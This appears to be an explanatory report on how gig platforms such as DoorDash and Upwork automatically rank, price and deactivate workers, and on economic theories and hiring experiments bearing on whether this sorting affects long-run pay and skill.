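# Gig work, wages and skill: how automated sorting of workers affects long-run careers

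## What automated worker classification is, and how careers normally raise pay

Automated worker classification is the use of software to rank, tier, match, price or exclude workers. Gig platforms, the apps and websites through which people drive passengers, deliver meals or do freelance jobs for pay by the task, rely on it heavily. "Automated sorting" is a clearer name, because American lawyers use "worker classification" to mean deciding whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor. Sorting affects which jobs a worker sees today and at what price. It is harder to establish whether sorting also changes what that worker earns in five or ten years, which depends on how it affects bargaining power, pay growth with experience and the skills people learn on the job.

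### Where the software sorts

DoorDash, the largest food-delivery app in the United States, starts sorting couriers before their first delivery. Every applicant must pass a background check, according to DoorDash's *Dasher Background Check FAQ*, and the steps in its *Dasher Signup Process* also include uploading government identification and a matching selfie. Applicants who pass the check may still be unable to start, because the company may temporarily close an area to newcomers when enough couriers are already active there. They can then wait for a notification, according to DoorDash's *New Dasher* help page.

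*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021), an account from inside the company, describes how DoorDash's dispatch system, DeepRed, matches orders to couriers in two steps. Statistical models first estimate when the food will be ready, how long each nearby courier would take and how likely each one is to accept. An optimisation program then scores and ranks the possible pairings. It may bundle two orders into one trip, or hold an order back because a better-placed courier will be free in a few minutes. The courier sees only an offer showing the pick-up and drop-off points, an estimated time and a guaranteed minimum payment.

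That payment starts from a base of $2 to $10 or more. DoorDash's *How Is Your Dasher Paid?* explains that the company sets the base by the offer's estimated time, distance and desirability, so an order that couriers tend to turn down has a higher base. At busy times the company adds "peak pay" in particular areas. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, by DoorDash engineers Feng, Liao and Xie (2026), describes software that chooses peak pay and the share of bundled orders together, for nearly half a million combinations of area and time. The software minimises delivery time within a budget, and its formula treats courier pay as a cost.

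Pay therefore varies from offer to offer, but whether it also varies from person to person is disputed. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) argues that it does: platforms have extended price discrimination from consumers to workers, and use opaque methods to set personalised hourly rates. When the public radio station WFDD (2023) carried a report on Dubal's work, Uber denied this, saying that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers". The DoorDash engineers provide narrower evidence. To learn how many extra hours peak pay brings in, they ran an experiment on a small share of couriers, with some versions paying a dollar more and others a dollar less. The experiment shows that a platform can pay two people differently for the same hour, although the difference need not depend on anything the company knows about them, as it would in the practice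 Dubal describes.

Tiers can make couriers' earnings differ even when the platform pays everyone the same for the same order. After 50 deliveries, a DoorDash courier qualifies for a rewards programme that combines six measures into one score: acceptance rate, completion rate, customer rating, punctuality, order quality and the number of orders in the last 30 days. The score determines whether the courier has Silver, Gold or Platinum status. According to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*, higher status brings priority for high-paying orders, and Platinum couriers can on average expect the shortest waits between offers. A courier with higher status may therefore earn more in an evening than one with lower status.

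Sorting can also remove workers from a platform. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained* sets a minimum customer rating of 4.2 stars out of 5 and a minimum completion rate of 90 percent, measured over the latest hundred ratings and orders respectively. An eleventh unfinished order in that window puts the account at risk of deactivation, though DoorDash excuses some failures outside the courier's control and offers an appeal. *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, includes a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of them said the platform later cleared them. The sample was not random, so the figures can't establish a rate for all platform workers, but they suggest that some are wrongly excluded.

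Freelance marketplaces rely more on how visible each worker is to clients. On Upwork, where clients hire writers, programmers and designers, freelancers name their own rates and software influences who gets noticed. Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score* describes a percentage that the company updates daily from client satisfaction and contract outcomes over the past 6, 12 and 24 months. A score of 90 or above can lead to a "Top Rated" badge and a higher place in search results, while a score below 79 makes new work harder to find. Upwork gives its highest badge to the top 1 percent of talent and shows it only to premium clients. It also takes a fee of between 0 and 15 percent of a freelancer's earnings. The fee differs by contract and stays fixed once a proposal or offer goes out. At $30 an hour, a freelancer takes home between $25.50 and $30.

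### Sorting and employment status

Employment status is whether the law treats someone as an employee, a contractor or something in between. In the United States, it determines whether the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance apply. Automated sorting is separate from employment status. The economist Andrew Garin points out in *Is gig work transforming the labor market?* (2024) that many cities treated taxi drivers as contractors for decades before any app ranked them. Software also now tracks the badge swipes and keystrokes of people who are clearly employees.

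Platforms usually treat workers as contractors while managing them through algorithms. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) objects that this combination lets companies avoid an employer's obligations while still controlling pay, tasks and suspensions. Lawyers and social scientists call this control algorithmic management, meaning software that does what a supervisor does. Wu's *The New Architecture of Control* (2025) argues that this transfer of managerial authority, more than flexible hours, is the defining feature of platform labour markets.

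Employment status also affects how companies sort workers. Under DoorDash's access policy, contractors "have the right to decline any opportunity offered to them". The company cannot order a courier to take a delivery, so it predicts who will accept and rewards those who accept often. DoorDash sets no minimum acceptance rate, but the rate counts toward a courier's tier. A courier who keeps refusing poorly paid orders keeps their account but may lose priority for well-paid ones. The federal minimum wage doesn't protect contractors either, so in places without their own pay rules, a low offer can stand as long as someone nearby accepts it.

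### The ordinary ladder

Unlike the courier, a kitchen assistant at one of the restaurants learns to cook on paid time, from people who already know how. After a year or two, the restaurant may promote the assistant to line cook, a different job with higher pay. Some employers also give raises for length of service, partly to keep people who would be costly to replace. At some point a hotel across town may offer better pay. Training, promotion, seniority pay and moves to better employers are the usual ways pay rises over a working life. Together they produce much of what economists call the return to experience, the extra hourly pay that comes with more time in a line of work.

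Much of this depends on what kind of skill the worker acquires. Knife work and running a busy station are general skills because they raise a cook's output in many kitchens. Knowing how DoorDash assigns orders, which offers to refuse, and how many a courier can refuse while keeping a Platinum score is a platform-specific skill, worth money on one app but little anywhere else. Couriers also learn general skills, such as finding their way around a city and handling annoyed customers, but many employers may already assume a new hire has them.

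The hotel's offer is the cook's outside option, the best pay the cook could get elsewhere. It can raise the cook's pay even if the cook stays, because the restaurant may match it. General skill improves a worker's outside option, while platform-specific skill can raise earnings only on that platform.

A new employer also has to believe that the worker has the skill. The cook has a reference from the head chef and a job title that other kitchens understand. These give the cook a portable reputation, which is a work record or rating that a worker can take to another platform or employer. A courier's star rating does not transfer in the same way, so a Platinum courier who joins a rival app starts there as a newcomer. Clients can see Upwork's score on a freelancer's profile, but an employer who has never used the site may not give it much weight.

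Platforms replace some parts of this career ladder and lack others. DoorDash offers couriers advice, such as carrying a hot bag, and gives new couriers special perks for their first 50 deliveries. It does not offer an apprenticeship, and close instruction would fit poorly with couriers' status as contractors, who are supposed to control how they do their work.

Couriers who move up a tier keep the same job, although the move resembles a promotion. A Platinum courier delivers the same meals as a beginner but sees the better orders earlier. When one courier gains priority, another waits longer, and having more couriers at Platinum does not increase the number of well-paid orders. A difference in earnings between tiers may therefore reflect how the platform distributes work, without anyone producing more.

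The contrast is sharpest in seniority pay. DoorDash keeps a lifetime count of a courier's orders but leaves it out of the tier score. The score's six measures cover either the latest hundred offers, orders or ratings, or the past 30 days. A courier with five years on the app who takes two months off to look after a parent comes back with a 30-day count of zero. An employer with a seniority scale would normally still count the five years. Upwork looks back further, up to two years, and its freelancers can raise their own rates as their record improves, so their position is closer to the cook's.

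Workers can still move to a better payer, and signing up with a second app is easy. Taking customers along is harder. DoorDash can deactivate workers who accept payment outside the app for work a customer requested through it. Upwork charges a conversion fee when a client wants to work off the platform with a freelancer found there. A self-employed gardener builds a career largely by keeping clients, and these rules restrict that or attach a fee to it.

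### Who does platform work

How much automated sorting can affect careers depends on how many people do gig work and how much they rely on it. The best US figures come from the tax forms that companies file when they pay contractors. In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used a list of more than 90 labour platforms and counted about 5.6 million people paid through them in 2023, up from 1.9 million in 2019. Most were drivers and couriers. Delivery accounts for most of the growth since 2020, and women's share of transport and delivery work rose from 36 percent in 2019 to 44 percent in 2021 and stayed there.

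The tax-form count is too low for ride-hailing. Delivery companies mostly report anyone they pay $600 or more, while ride-hailing companies typically use a form that the law requires only above $20,000 and 200 transactions, so many part-time drivers are not counted. Part of the measured rise may therefore be drivers who switched to delivery and began to be counted. Surveys produce larger numbers. In a Federal Reserve survey that Wu cites, 9 percent of people reported income from short-term tasks in 2024, while the tax forms show 3.2 percent of the workforce on platforms in 2021. Garin attributes such gaps to different questions asked of different populations, and recommends following one source over time.

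Most of these people make under $2,500 a year from platforms, according to Garin, and spend a large part of it on fuel and car maintenance. In the 2023 tax tables, about seven in ten also had wages from an employer. Among the roughly 3 million who filed a business-income schedule, 82 percent reported profits below $15,000, about what a full year at the federal minimum wage would bring. The other 530,000 or so reported more. Estimates of how many people depend mainly on platforms differ. Garin says about a quarter do, while Garin and colleagues report that around 85 percent were supplementing a main wage job in the years before the pandemic.

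An average over all platform workers therefore mostly reflects people with another job. If sorting cut platform pay by 10% for someone who earns $2,500 a year from it, they would lose $250 a year, which would hardly affect their lifetime earnings. A 10% cut for a full-time driver could mean missed rent. Full-time drivers are also easier to replace because apps let in occasional drivers who, as Garin notes, will often accept lower rates for quick cash, so the platform can quickly get the same trip from someone else at little extra cost.

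Many people leave platform work too soon to build a career in it. Of about 3 million people who received platform payments in 2020, 1.2 million had none on record in 2021. Some may only have dropped below a reporting threshold, but turnover on that scale leaves little time for experience to raise workers' pay, however the software classifies them.

### Gig work, sorting and job loss

Earlier research also found that many people turn to gig work after losing a job. Garin and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they treat as suggestive. Industries where more workers drew unemployment benefits in 2020 also had more workers enter platform work for the first time in 2020 and 2021. This makes it harder to tell how platform work itself affects careers. Suppose a hotel receptionist loses her job, delivers meals for two years and five years later earns less than former colleagues who kept theirs.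 The layoff may have lowered her pay, as may the two years away from hotel work or an app that kept offering her the worst orders.

The effects of gig work, sorting and job loss have to be measured with different comparisons. To measure the effect of gig work, a researcher needs to compare people in the receptionist's position who turned to a platform with those who did not. The effect of sorting can be measured only by comparing workers on the same platform whom the software treated differently, such as couriers just above and just below the cut-off for a tier. Tax forms cannot be used for this because they record who paid whom and how much, but not ratings, rankings or refused offers. To measure the effect of losing an ordinary job, a researcher needs to compare people who lost one with similar people who did not, including the many who never used a delivery app.

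## Theory: who gains when a worker becomes more skilled

An experienced worker usually produces more in an hour than a beginner. How much of that extra output the worker receives as pay depends on who bore the cost of the learning, who else would hire the worker, and how easily the employer could find someone nearly as good. Economists developed this theory for factories and offices, where people often stay for years, and parts of it need changing for a courier who can log off in the middle of an evening.

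### Who pays for training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, began with a labour market in which many firms compete for each worker. Competition pushes the wage up to the worker's marginal product, the value that one more worker adds to output. Training has an upfront cost, including the trainer's time and the trainee's lost work, and raises output later. Who pays for the training depends on how useful the skill is at other firms.

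Suppose a kitchen assistant could produce $18 an hour, and that learning to cook uses up $4 an hour for a year. Afterwards the cook produces $24 an hour in any kitchen. If the restaurant that did the teaching offers less than $24, a rival will hire the cook away. If it pays the full $24, it never recovers the cost of the lessons. It will therefore teach only if the assistant covers that cost, by accepting $14 an hour during the training year. In Becker's notation, the trainee's wage is

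W₀ = MP′₀ − C,

where MP′₀ is what the trainee could have produced and C is the full cost of training. With general skill, the worker pays and the worker gains.

Becker was replying to an old worry that firms would not train people for fear of losing them to competitors. He pointed out that nobody can use a skill without the permission of the person who has it, so trainees have a reason to pay for the training themselves. The US military, by contrast, bore much of the cost of training people in skills that civilian employers wanted, then paid them less than those employers did, and many left. Well over 90 percent of American commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the armed forces.

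Skill that is useful at only one firm does not raise the wage a worker could get elsewhere. A firm that pays for all the training loses its investment if the worker quits, and a worker who pays for it all loses theirs if they are laid off. Becker concluded that the firm and the worker would share both the cost and the return. When the firm collects a fraction a of the return, the trainee's wage is MP′₀ − (1 − a)C. If training costs $4 an hour and the split is even, the trainee gives up $2 an hour during training and later earns somewhat more than other employers would pay, which gives the worker a reason to stay.

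Becker also noted that a firm's knowledge of which workers are talented counts as a specific investment, provided the firm can keep it from competitors. A platform's private records on its workers fit that description. An employer has monopsony power when it can pay workers less than they contribute because few leave when pay falls. Becker thought practically all training would be specific for an employer with a great deal of this power, since trained workers would have nowhere else to take their skills.

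### Why some firms pay for general skills

In Becker's competitive market, employers never pay for general training, but in practice some do. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, cite German apprenticeships as an example. Outside boards examine the apprentices, which suggests that much of what they learn is general, and each apprentice costs a large firm more than 7,500 marks a year, net of the value of the apprentice's output. American temporary-help agencies also paid the full monetary cost of teaching new staff typing and computing.

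In this explanation, an employer's gain from training depends on how fast outside pay rises with skill. Suppose changing jobs costs any worker the equivalent of $3 an hour. The employer can then pay $17 to someone who produces $20, and $21 to someone who produces $24. Its profit is $3 either way, so it has no reason to train the less skilled worker. Now suppose that skilled workers lose more by moving, so that $19 is enough to keep the one who produces $24. Training then raises the employer's profit from $3 to $5 an hour, and the employer will pay for it if the cost is low enough. Economists call it wage compression when pay rises with skill but by less than output does.

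In the general version, f(τ) is the output of a worker with skill τ, v(τ) is what that worker could earn elsewhere and c(τ) is the cost of the training. The worker captures a share β of the gain from staying, and q is the probability that worker and firm part. The firm trains up to the point where

(1 − β)(1 − q)[f′(τ) − v′(τ)] = c′(τ).

The left side is the product of the firm's share, the chance that the worker is still there, and the amount by which a little more skill raises output more than it raises outside pay. The right side is the cost of that extra skill. If outside pay rises as fast as output, the left side is zero, which is Becker's result.

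Several features of real labour markets could compress pay. A worker who quits may spend time unemployed, and the next employer will also keep part of the output. Private information can have a larger effect. Acemoglu and Pischke describe an extreme case in which trained workers turn out to be either able or useless, and only the current employer finds out which. Say that half of 100 workers are able, and that one in ten of those leaves for personal reasons. The job seekers are then 50 useless workers and 5 able ones. Other employers cannot tell them apart, so they offer one-eleventh of an able worker's output, or $2 an hour to someone who produces $22. Real differences are much smaller, but German evidence is consistent with this effect. Apprentices who left their firm because of the military draft, a reason that new employers could see, later earned more than those who stayed or quit for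 other reasons.

A minimum wage can also have this effect. Suppose a worker produces $20, could earn $16 elsewhere, and must by law be paid $18. If training raises the worker's output to $22 and outside pay to $18, the wage stays at $18 and the employer keeps the extra $2. In Becker's market, a wage floor can only hinder training, because it stops trainees from accepting low pay while they learn. Acemoglu and Pischke report that some studies of actual minimum wages find less training and others find no effect.

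*Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* argues that firms may pay for general training without wage compression, though it accepts that compression makes them more willing to do so. But when workers pay for their own training, compression reduces how much they learn, because they get less of the return.

### When workers can leave at any hour

Couriers mostly pay for their own learning, as Becker would expect. Because they are paid by the task, a beginner who needs 40 minutes for a delivery that takes a veteran 25 gets the same fee, and so earns less per hour while learning the streets. The platform does not have to set a trainee wage. For platform-specific skill, Becker's theory implies that the courier and the platform share the costs and that the courier gets some reward for staying. But the platform can change its rules or close the account, so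 a courier has reason to be wary of investing much in learning the app.

A platform may still gain from paying for training even though workers can leave at any hour. In Acemoglu and Pischke's formula, q is the chance that the worker actually leaves, and someone with poor alternatives may stay for years. But turnover on platforms is high, roughly 40 percent a year in the tax records. If q is 0.4, β is 0.5, and a lesson raises a worker's output by $10 an hour and outside pay by $4, the platform can expect to gain 0.5 × 0.6 × $6, or $1.80 an hour. If a rival app would pay the full $10 for the same improvement, the platform can expect to gain nothing.

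Freelance sites have a somewhat different incentive because they keep a share of the customer's payment, called the take rate. If a freelancer learns enough to charge $40 an hour instead of $30, a site with a 10 percent take rate receives an extra $1 an hour for as long as the work stays on the site. An employer able to teach skills useful only in its own business also has more reason to invest in general ones, according to *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002). A platform with complicated software of its own might therefore teach some skills that are useful elsewhere.

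A company may prefer to put the knowledge in its software. Becker's argument depends on the worker owning the skill, but route guidance or a suggested reply to an angry customer belongs to the company. It stays when the worker leaves and can help the next beginner on the same day. High turnover therefore weakens the case for building such tools much less than it weakens the case for training people. How the tools affect experienced workers depends on what happens when beginners become nearly as productive as those workers.

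### The bargain with a replaceable worker

Acemoglu and Pischke use a standard model of bargaining in which each side gets at least what it could have without a deal, and the two then divide the rest. An experienced worker who produces p_e an hour earns

w = v + β(p_e − v − π₀).

Here v is the worker's outside option, π₀ is the profit the firm could make without this worker, and β is the worker's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Acemoglu and Pischke set π₀ to zero, as if the job would otherwise stand empty. A platform can give the job to someone else. If novices are abundant, produce p_n an hour and accept b, the platform's alternative is worth p_n − b. Suppose also that other employers give no credit for experience on the platform, so that the experienced worker could get only b elsewhere. The formula becomes

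w = b + β(p_e − p_n).

Experienced workers earn a premium only on the gap between their output and a novice's. Suppose the wage without a premium, b, is $15 an hour, the worker's share of the gap, β, is one half, and the experienced worker's output, p_e, is $30 an hour. When novices produce $20 an hour, the experienced worker earns 15 + 0.5 × 10, or $20. If software raises novice output to $28 and leaves the experienced worker's at $30, that worker becomes easier to replace, and the wage falls to 15 + 0.5 × 2, or $16.

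A portable record changes what an experienced worker can earn elsewhere. Suppose the worker produces $30 an hour on the platform, and another employer who can see the worker's history would pay $18 because of it, while novices still accept $15. If novices produce $20, the platform could make $5 an hour from a novice. That leaves 30 − 18 − 5, or $7, to divide, and an equal split gives the experienced worker a wage of $21.50. If novices produce $28, the platform could make $13 from a novice, so it will pay the experienced worker at most $17, and the worker will leave for the job that pays $18.

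| | Novices produce $20 | Novices produce $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's hourly profit on a novice | $5 | $13 |
| Experienced worker's pay without a portable record | $20 | $16 |
| Platform's hourly profit on that worker | $10 | $14 |
| Experienced worker's pay with a portable record | $21.50 | $18, at another employer |

The portable record is worth $1.50 an hour to the worker when novices produce $20, and $2 when they produce $28. It limits how far pay can fall, even though the worker has to move to benefit, but it does not restore the old wage.

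The change also affects people who have not yet learned the job. Without a portable record, becoming experienced raises a worker's pay by $5 an hour when novices produce $20 an hour, but by only $1 when they produce $28. If learning the job costs a novice $3,000 in slow or unpaid hours, recovering that money takes 600 hours at the higher premium, or about seven months at 20 hours a week. At the lower premium it takes 3,000 hours, or almost three years. Many platform workers leave before then, so fewer would find the effort worthwhile.

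More bargaining power raises a skilled worker's pay mainly when that worker produces much more than a novice. Raising bargaining power, β, from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts pay from $20 to $23 when novices produce $20, but only from $16 to $16.60 when they produce $28. Even with all the bargaining power, a skilled worker would get only $17 when novices produce $28.

A rise in novice pay, b, can matter more. If b rises from $15 to $18 everywhere, experienced workers gain the full $3. If a pay floor raises novice pay only on this platform, an experienced worker could still earn only $15 elsewhere. When novices produce $20, the experienced worker's pay then rises by $1.50, to $21.50, because replacing that worker has become more expensive. Competition for the newly productive novices could also push up b. After the software arrives, b would have to reach $19 for the experienced worker to earn $20 again,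 and any further rise would leave experienced workers better off than before. The prediction that their pay will fall therefore depends on novices remaining plentiful.

The premium also depends on whom the software helps. If it added $8 to everyone's hourly output, the output gap would stay at $10 and the experienced worker would still earn $20. A tool that experts use better than beginners would widen the gap and raise the premium.

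Another assumption is that the platform can bring in a novice immediately and at no cost. If replacing the worker costs k dollars an hour in delay and extra checking, pay is b + β(p_e − p_n + k). With k at $2, the experienced worker earns $21 when novices produce $20, and $17 when they produce $28. Fast dispatch reduces k, so automated sorting could lower experienced workers' pay without making any novice more skilled.

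The number of jobs must also be limited, because otherwise a platform making $13 an hour on each novice would keep adding novices. On a delivery app, the number of orders limits the work available on any given evening, but over several years a better or cheaper service may attract more customers and raise demand for workers of every kind.

Couriers can only accept or decline an offer, so β is best understood in their case as the share of the gain that a platform's pay rules pass on to them. If a platform makes final offers and knows exactly what each worker could earn elsewhere, β is zero. Pay then equals the outside option at every level of skill, so software that helps novices has no premium to remove. Upwork freelancers name their own rates, so their situation is closer to the bargain in the formula.

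### One posted wage or a separate offer to each worker

An employer can also hold pay down without replacing anyone. Its power to do so depends on ε, the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage of its workforce that it would lose by cutting pay 1 percent. Suppose a firm pays each of 100 workers $20 an hour and ε is 2. To attract one more worker, it must raise pay by half a percent, or 10 cents, for everybody. The extra worker costs about $20 in wages plus $10 in raises for the others, so the firm stops hiring when another worker would add less than $30. In general,

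wage = marginal product × ε/(1 + ε).

With a marginal product of $30, the wage is $20 when ε is 2, $27 when ε is 9 and $10 when ε is one half. The economist Arthur Pigou called the gap between contribution and pay, as a share of the wage, the rate of exploitation. It equals 1/ε, according to *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, an article on the economic history site EH.net. *Monopsony power in the labor market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) uses the term "markdown" for the same ratio. It is the percentage by which pay would rise if the employer lost its monopsony power, so the worker paid $20 would get 50 percent more. Researchers have estimated ε for online task work, and this report gives their results with the freelance and microtask records.

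In this model, skill still raises pay, because the wage is a fixed fraction of marginal product as long as ε stays the same. When ε is 2, a worker whose marginal product rises from $30 to $36 sees their pay rise from $20 to $24. But if the skill is useful only on one platform, experienced workers may become less likely to leave, which would lower their ε and take away part of the raise.

The formula assumes that everyone doing the same job gets the same wage. Software makes it easier to offer each worker a different amount. Suppose an hour of delivery is worth $25 to a platform, and five couriers would accept no less than $12, $15, $18, $21 and $24. The most profitable single wage is $18. Three couriers accept it, and the platform makes $7 on each. The surplus on a job is its value to the buyer minus the least the worker would accept for it. For these three jobs it totals $30, of which the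 platform gets $21 and the couriers $9.

If the platform knows each courier's minimum, it can offer exactly that. All five work, the surplus grows to $35 and the platform keeps all of it. The platform can now hire another courier without raising the others' pay, so the elasticity formula does not apply. Average pay is still $18, so a researcher who looked only at that would not see that the couriers had lost everything they used to gain from the work.

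If a platform offers each courier the least they will accept, a courier who becomes more skilled earns more only if that minimum rises. Skill that other employers cannot see would bring no raise, and a history of accepting poor offers could lead to more of them. In practice, a platform has to guess each courier's minimum, and if the guess is too low, the order waits. Dubal and Uber disagree about whether platforms use such guesses to set different pay for different people.

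### Why seniority pay needs a lasting promise

Pay can rise with time in a job even when output does not. In *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982), Lazear restated a 1979 argument that employers may pay workers less than they produce early in a career and more later. This gives workers a reason to work hard throughout, because they would lose the better-paid years if they were dismissed. For example, a worker who produces $25 an hour for 20 years might receive $20 an hour for the first ten and $30 for the last ten. Ignoring interest, total pay equals total output. At 2,000 working hours a year, the employer owes the worker $100,000 after ten years.

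Lazear looked for signs of this debt in 244 of the largest American pension plans, which covered about 8 million workers. Many offered a more valuable pension to people who retired early. Lazear reasoned that a firm would pay workers to leave only if their wages exceeded the value of what they produced. The evidence is indirect because the plans contain no data on workers' output.

The arrangement gives the employer a reason to cheat, since in the example it could save $100,000 by dismissing the worker after ten years. A firm that did this openly would lose its reputation, but Neumark and Stock (1999), in *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency*, point out that it could blame a fall in demand and workers might never learn the truth. They argue that laws against dismissing people because of age make the employer's promise more believable. They studied American states that passed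 such laws at different dates and found that earnings rose more steeply with age for people who entered the labour market after the laws were passed. That fits Lazear's theory, although they acknowledge that the laws could also have encouraged workers to invest more in their own skills.

A gig platform makes no comparable promise, so a courier who accepted low pay for five years in the hope of high pay later would have no promise to enforce. DoorDash also bases its tiers only on recent work.

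Monitoring also reduces the need for seniority pay. In the model that Neumark and Stock use, a worker who slacks saves an effort cost e but has a probability q of getting caught and losing a future stake R. (This q is separate from the turnover rate above.) Working hard is the better choice when R is at least e/q. If the effort cost is $50 a week and a supervisor catches one lapse in 20, the job must offer a stake of $1,000. If software catches half of all lapses, $100 is enough. So even an employer that could make a binding promise would have less reason to make one once software tracks the work closely.

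### Ratings and the discovery of talent

The argument so far has assumed that buyers know what each worker can do. Often they do not, and ratings can then raise pay by revealing it. Suppose half of all new freelancers produce $10 an hour and half produce $30, but nobody can tell which is which. Buyers then expect $20 from each of them, and an unrated freelancer who produces $30 earns $15. Once a public rating reveals that freelancer's output, the bargaining formula raises the wage to $20, even though the freelancer is no more skilled than before. The rating widens the gap that buyers see between workers, whereas software guidance narrows the gap in what workers produce.

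The economist Marko Terviö's theory of talent discovery explains why too few newcomers may get the chance to show what they can do. At equal pay, a buyer will pick a known worker who produces $22 over a newcomer expected to produce $20. Yet trying the newcomer has an even chance of revealing that they could produce $30 for many years. The buyer gets little of that benefit, because a newcomer who earns a good public rating can raise their price or work for someone else. As with Becker's general training, the newcomer would have to pay for the trial by accepting low pay at first, which people without savings may be unable to do. Known but mediocre workers then keep their jobs, and proven good workers are scarce and expensive.

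Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, tested this with four decades of performance records from a market for star workers. More than a fifth of the experienced people firms hired had shown less ability than the average recent novice. About 40 percent fell below the standard that would maximise the workforce's average ability in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised that average by 0.1 standard deviations, a modest gain. Low-paid task work may differ, since a poor choice of courier only makes one customer's meal late.

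Who gains from a rating depends largely on who can see it. If only the platform can see it, the platform can send good workers to difficult jobs without paying them more, and Acemoglu and Pischke's example of private information suggests that other employers will undervalue those workers. If buyers on the site can see it, they can compete for the best workers there. Workers also get better offers from elsewhere only if their reputation is portable. Ratings hurt some workers, such as the freelancer revealed to produce $10, who loses work they used to get because buyers lacked that information.

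### Predictions that data could contradict

The replaceability bargain predicts that the premium for experience will shrink when software raises novices' output but not experienced workers'. If the output gap closed and novices remained plentiful, but the premium stayed the same, the theory would be wrong for that market. A test needs data on output as well as pay, because the theory also predicts a steady premium if the software helps everyone equally. Restrictions on entry allow another test, since experienced couriers should lose less in areas an app has closed to newcomers than in areas anyone can join.

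Portable records should lead either to higher pay on the platform or to more workers leaving for better jobs. If employers see a verified record and make no better offers, the record has not changed the worker's outside option, so there is no reason to expect a gain.

Ratings have the opposite effect to guidance. When a site publishes evaluations of newcomers, those with good ones should get more work or higher pay, and those with poor ones less. One trial, described with the hiring experiments, tested this directly. Ratings also make ordinary pay records harder to interpret. If low-rated workers leave, average pay will rise with experience even if nobody's skill or pay has changed. Following the same workers over time avoids that mistake, but it still cannot separate learning a skill from gaining recognition for one.

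The theories disagree most clearly about who pays for training in general skills that rival employers can easily see and reward. Becker's competitive model predicts that the platform will pay nothing. Acemoglu and Pischke predict that it will pay if training raises workers' outside wages by less than their output, and that it will pay less where turnover is higher. Neither theory would easily explain a platform that paid to train workers who were likely to leave soon and whose pay elsewhere rose as much as their output.

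Testing whether pay offers are individualized requires comparing what different workers are offered for the same job at the same moment. If offers are personal in the way that worries Dubal, workers with worse alternatives should see lower amounts. Equal offers to workers with very different alternatives would be evidence against this, but average pay could not show whether offers differ in this way.

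Lazear's theory predicts little seniority pay where nobody can enforce a promise of higher pay later and software monitors the work closely. A courier with five years on an app should therefore earn about as much for an identical order as an equally reliable newcomer. If long-serving couriers regularly earned more, with no difference in speed, reliability or the orders they chose, the platform would be rewarding loyalty, which it has little reason to do under the theory.

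## Hiring experiments: what employers make of gig experience

Whether a year of deliveries improves a courier's other job options depends on how other employers view that experience. This is hard to tell from records of real job seekers, because couriers may differ from other applicants in ways that recruiters notice but researchers don't. Researchers avoid this problem by using fictitious applicants, whose characteristics they control.

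### How to value one line on a CV

In a correspondence experiment, researchers write several applications of similar quality and randomly choose which ones mention a gig job, such as courier work. They send the applications to employers with real vacancies and count the callbacks, which are invitations to interview or requests for more information. The applications still differ in schooling, hobbies and layout, but random assignment balances those differences across a large sample. A gap in callbacks too large to be explained by chance can therefore be attributed to the gig job.

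These experiments need large samples. Suppose employers reply to 200 of 1,000 applications that mention the gig job and to 170 of 1,000 that don't. The gap is 3 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twelve. The experiments also measure employers' opinion of gig work, including any mistaken beliefs, rather than what couriers learn from it.

### A year on a delivery app in Sweden

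Hensvik and Adermon (2020), in *Gig-Jobs*, answered 3,329 advertisements for entry-level work in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö between March and October 2018. Most of the jobs were in shops, kitchens, cleaning, care and offices. Each employer received three applications, usually a working day apart, for a total of 9,987. The invented applicants were young men about a year out of a vocational high school. One was delivering restaurant food by bicycle for a well-known app company, one was delivering mail, and one had been out of work since leaving school 7 to 15 months earlier. Each applicant also had either a Swedish-sounding or an Arabic-sounding name, assigned by computer.

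The basic comparison takes the form

callback = α + β₁ × (ordinary job) + β₂ × (gig job) + ν + η + error.

Here β₁ and β₂ are the gains from each kind of job relative to unemployment. The term ν accounts for differences in how often employers reply, and η for differences in how appealing the application templates are. To see whether the gains depend on the applicant's name, the economists estimated them separately for the two groups.

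| Applicant's situation | Callbacks, Swedish-sounding name | Callbacks, Arabic-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 17.3% | 10.6% |
| Delivering food for an app | 19.6% | 10.3% |
| Delivering mail | 21.3% | 10.1% |

For applicants with Swedish-sounding names, app work raised callbacks by 2.3 percentage points compared with unemployment, and the mail job raised them by 4 points. With ν and η in the equation, the gains are 2 and 3.5 points. Hensvik and Adermon treat only the gain from the mail job as statistically significant. The margin of error for the adjusted app work estimate runs from about half a point below zero to more than four points above it. The difference between app work and the mail job is not significant either. The results are therefore compatible with app work having no effect on callbacks for these applicants, and also with it helping them as much as the mail job.

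The experiment was too small to estimate this more precisely. The two economists' preregistered plan, *Gig Jobs* (Adermon and Hensvik, 2018), set a target of 8,000 applications, enough to detect a difference of 2 points across the whole sample. But app work made a visible difference only for applicants with Swedish-sounding names, who were half of the sample. With about 1,650 applications in each comparison group, a real effect of 2 points would be statistically significant in well under half of such experiments. The estimate also changed as the sample grew, with an unadjusted gain from app work of 3.5 points in the first 8,001 applications.

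Even taken at face value, the gain from app courier work is modest. Applicants with Swedish-sounding names would send about 5.8 applications per callback if unemployed, 5.1 if working as app couriers and 4.7 if working as mail carriers. Sending about 0.7 fewer applications per callback would not change many careers, unless the extra callbacks came from better employers.

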